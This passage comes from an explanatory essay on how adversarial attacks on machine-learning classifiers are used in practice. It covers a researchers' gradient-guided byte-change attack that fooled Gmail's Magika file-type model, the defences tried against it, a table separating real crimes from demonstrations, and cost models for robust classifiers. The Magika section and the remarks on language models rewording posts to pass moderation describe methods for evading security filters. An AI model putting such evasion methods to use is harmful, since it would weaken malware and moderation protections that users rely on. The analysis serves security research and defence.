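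Attackers can usually choose their starting input, and what they must preserve depends on their purpose. Someone streaming a pirated football match has to keep it watchable, but viewers won't report an odd tint. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. The phishing pages fit this criticism too, because cropping or stretching a logo changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, but the victim still recognises the company.

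Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about malware in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. A file that does harm when it runs is malicious no matter how many bytes the attacker has changed, and changing 100 bytes is not necessarily more noticeable than changing 10.

One reply is that worst-case tests measure what a defence can withstand, regardless of who is attacking it today. This is persuasive when a model fails the test, because if tiny changes fool it, an attacker with the same knowledge who can make larger changes can fool it too. Passing is less informative, because a model that resists every change below 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone crops the picture.

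### A gradient-based attack on Gmail

Gmail identifies each attachment's file type, partly with a neural network called Magika, and then sends the file to a malware scanner for that type. Running its most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another file type may never have to fool the PDF scanner.

Google had published Magika, the model Gmail was using, which gave outsiders white-box access. Nasr and colleagues adapted the token search that Zou's team had used on chatbots, restricting it to bytes they could change without breaking the file. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to an account of their own. They had to make further changes to get past Gmail's other checks, and some computers might not have been able to open the resulting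 file.

Google has since deployed a private version of Magika that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before classifying them. The researchers attacked this defence by training 512 substitute models with different keys. Even with 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time.

The two success rates don't isolate the effect of the scrambling, because the second attacker had also lost access to the real model. But when the researchers only retrained Magika and kept the new version secret, an attacker with enough substitute models did almost as well as one who had the real parameters. They also tried adversarial training against 15-byte changes, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

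Nasr and colleagues don't report any criminal use of the attack. It is still a good counterexample to the claim that computing gradients is never worth an attacker's effort, because the model was public and they describe the usual alternative, disguising the malware itself, as laborious.

### Could automation change what attackers do?

Apruzzese's argument depends on costs, which may have changed since 2022. That year Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that building a tool that can produce many attacks with no obvious common pattern is the expensive part of an attack, not the optimisation.

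Language models can now do some of this work. Someone with no expertise could run a system like the one that rewrote posts in the moderation tests described earlier. They wouldn't need gradients, because rewriting a post until it passes is trial and error. Criminals have already adopted the hacking agent ARTEX, so they are evidently willing to use AI tools. This is a reason to expect more automated evasion, but it doesn't show how much already happens.

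### Incidents, demonstrations and forecasts

Lists of "real-world" attacks often mix crimes with experiments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews eight well-known cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. The table combines three of these cases with evidence given above and a forecast by the market-research firm Gartner, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues.

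| Case | Kind of evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud against a Chinese tax office | Crime that took $77 million | Stolen photographs and deepfakes that fooled face recognition |
| Phishing pages from July 2022 | Attempts by criminals | Blurring, cropping and similar tricks |
| Cylance malware detector | Demonstration, disclosed to the company | Text from trusted files added to malware |
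| Proofpoint spam filter | Demonstration, disclosed to the company | Surrogate model and transfer |
| Gmail's Magika | Demonstration, with permission | Gradient-guided search |
| 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would use adversarial examples, poisoning or model theft | Forecast by Gartner in 2020 | – |

The methods in research papers appear only among the demonstrations. The demonstrations prove that these attacks are possible, and the Cylance and Proofpoint cases involved commercial products, but they don't show that criminals use the methods. Gartner didn't base its forecast on counted attacks, and nothing in the incident database or the surveys suggests that the forecast was close to right.

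### Can system design replace robust models?

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust models, because they can make attacks rarer or less useful in other ways. They can require an account or a second check before the model makes a prediction, add hand-written rules, retrain often so that an attack soon stops working, and have people check a random sample of the model's decisions.

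They also estimate when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all errors cost the same, the two models break even, ignoring training costs, when

z = A · p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points. But errors seldom cost the same. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their starting equation gives

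z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

In card fraud, whether a robust model is worth using depends on how many fraudsters adapt to evade detection. Suppose that a model is 95% accurate, that 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, as in the European data, and that every fraudster tries to evade the model. If all errors cost the same, a robust model is worth using only if it loses no more than 0.16 points of accuracy. If a missed attack costs 40 times as much as an ordinary error, which is usually a false alarm, the limit rises to 6.1 points. With the same 40-to-1 cost ratio, it falls to 0.6 points if only one fraudster in ten adapts. The studies of fraud described earlier don't measure how many do.

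Banks already use many of the measures that Raff and colleagues recommend, such as hand-written rules and frequent retraining. Retraining can backfire, though, when the new data include undetected frauds. Raff and colleagues list banks among the exceptions that need robust models, along with governments and companies whose models go into other companies' products.

Social media platforms are not on that list, but system design protects them less well. They can limit automated posting and fake accounts, as Facebook does, but they can't restrict ordinary users much. Someone who rewords a banned post by hand can pass every other check, which leaves only the check on content to stop them.

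Random checks can measure this problem but not solve it. If moderators examine 3,000 randomly chosen posts that the software allowed and find none that break the rules, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of allowed posts do. On a platform with a million posts a day, that could still leave about 1,000 rule-breaking posts daily. A model that resists only small perturbations would miss many of these too, since people can reword a post completely.
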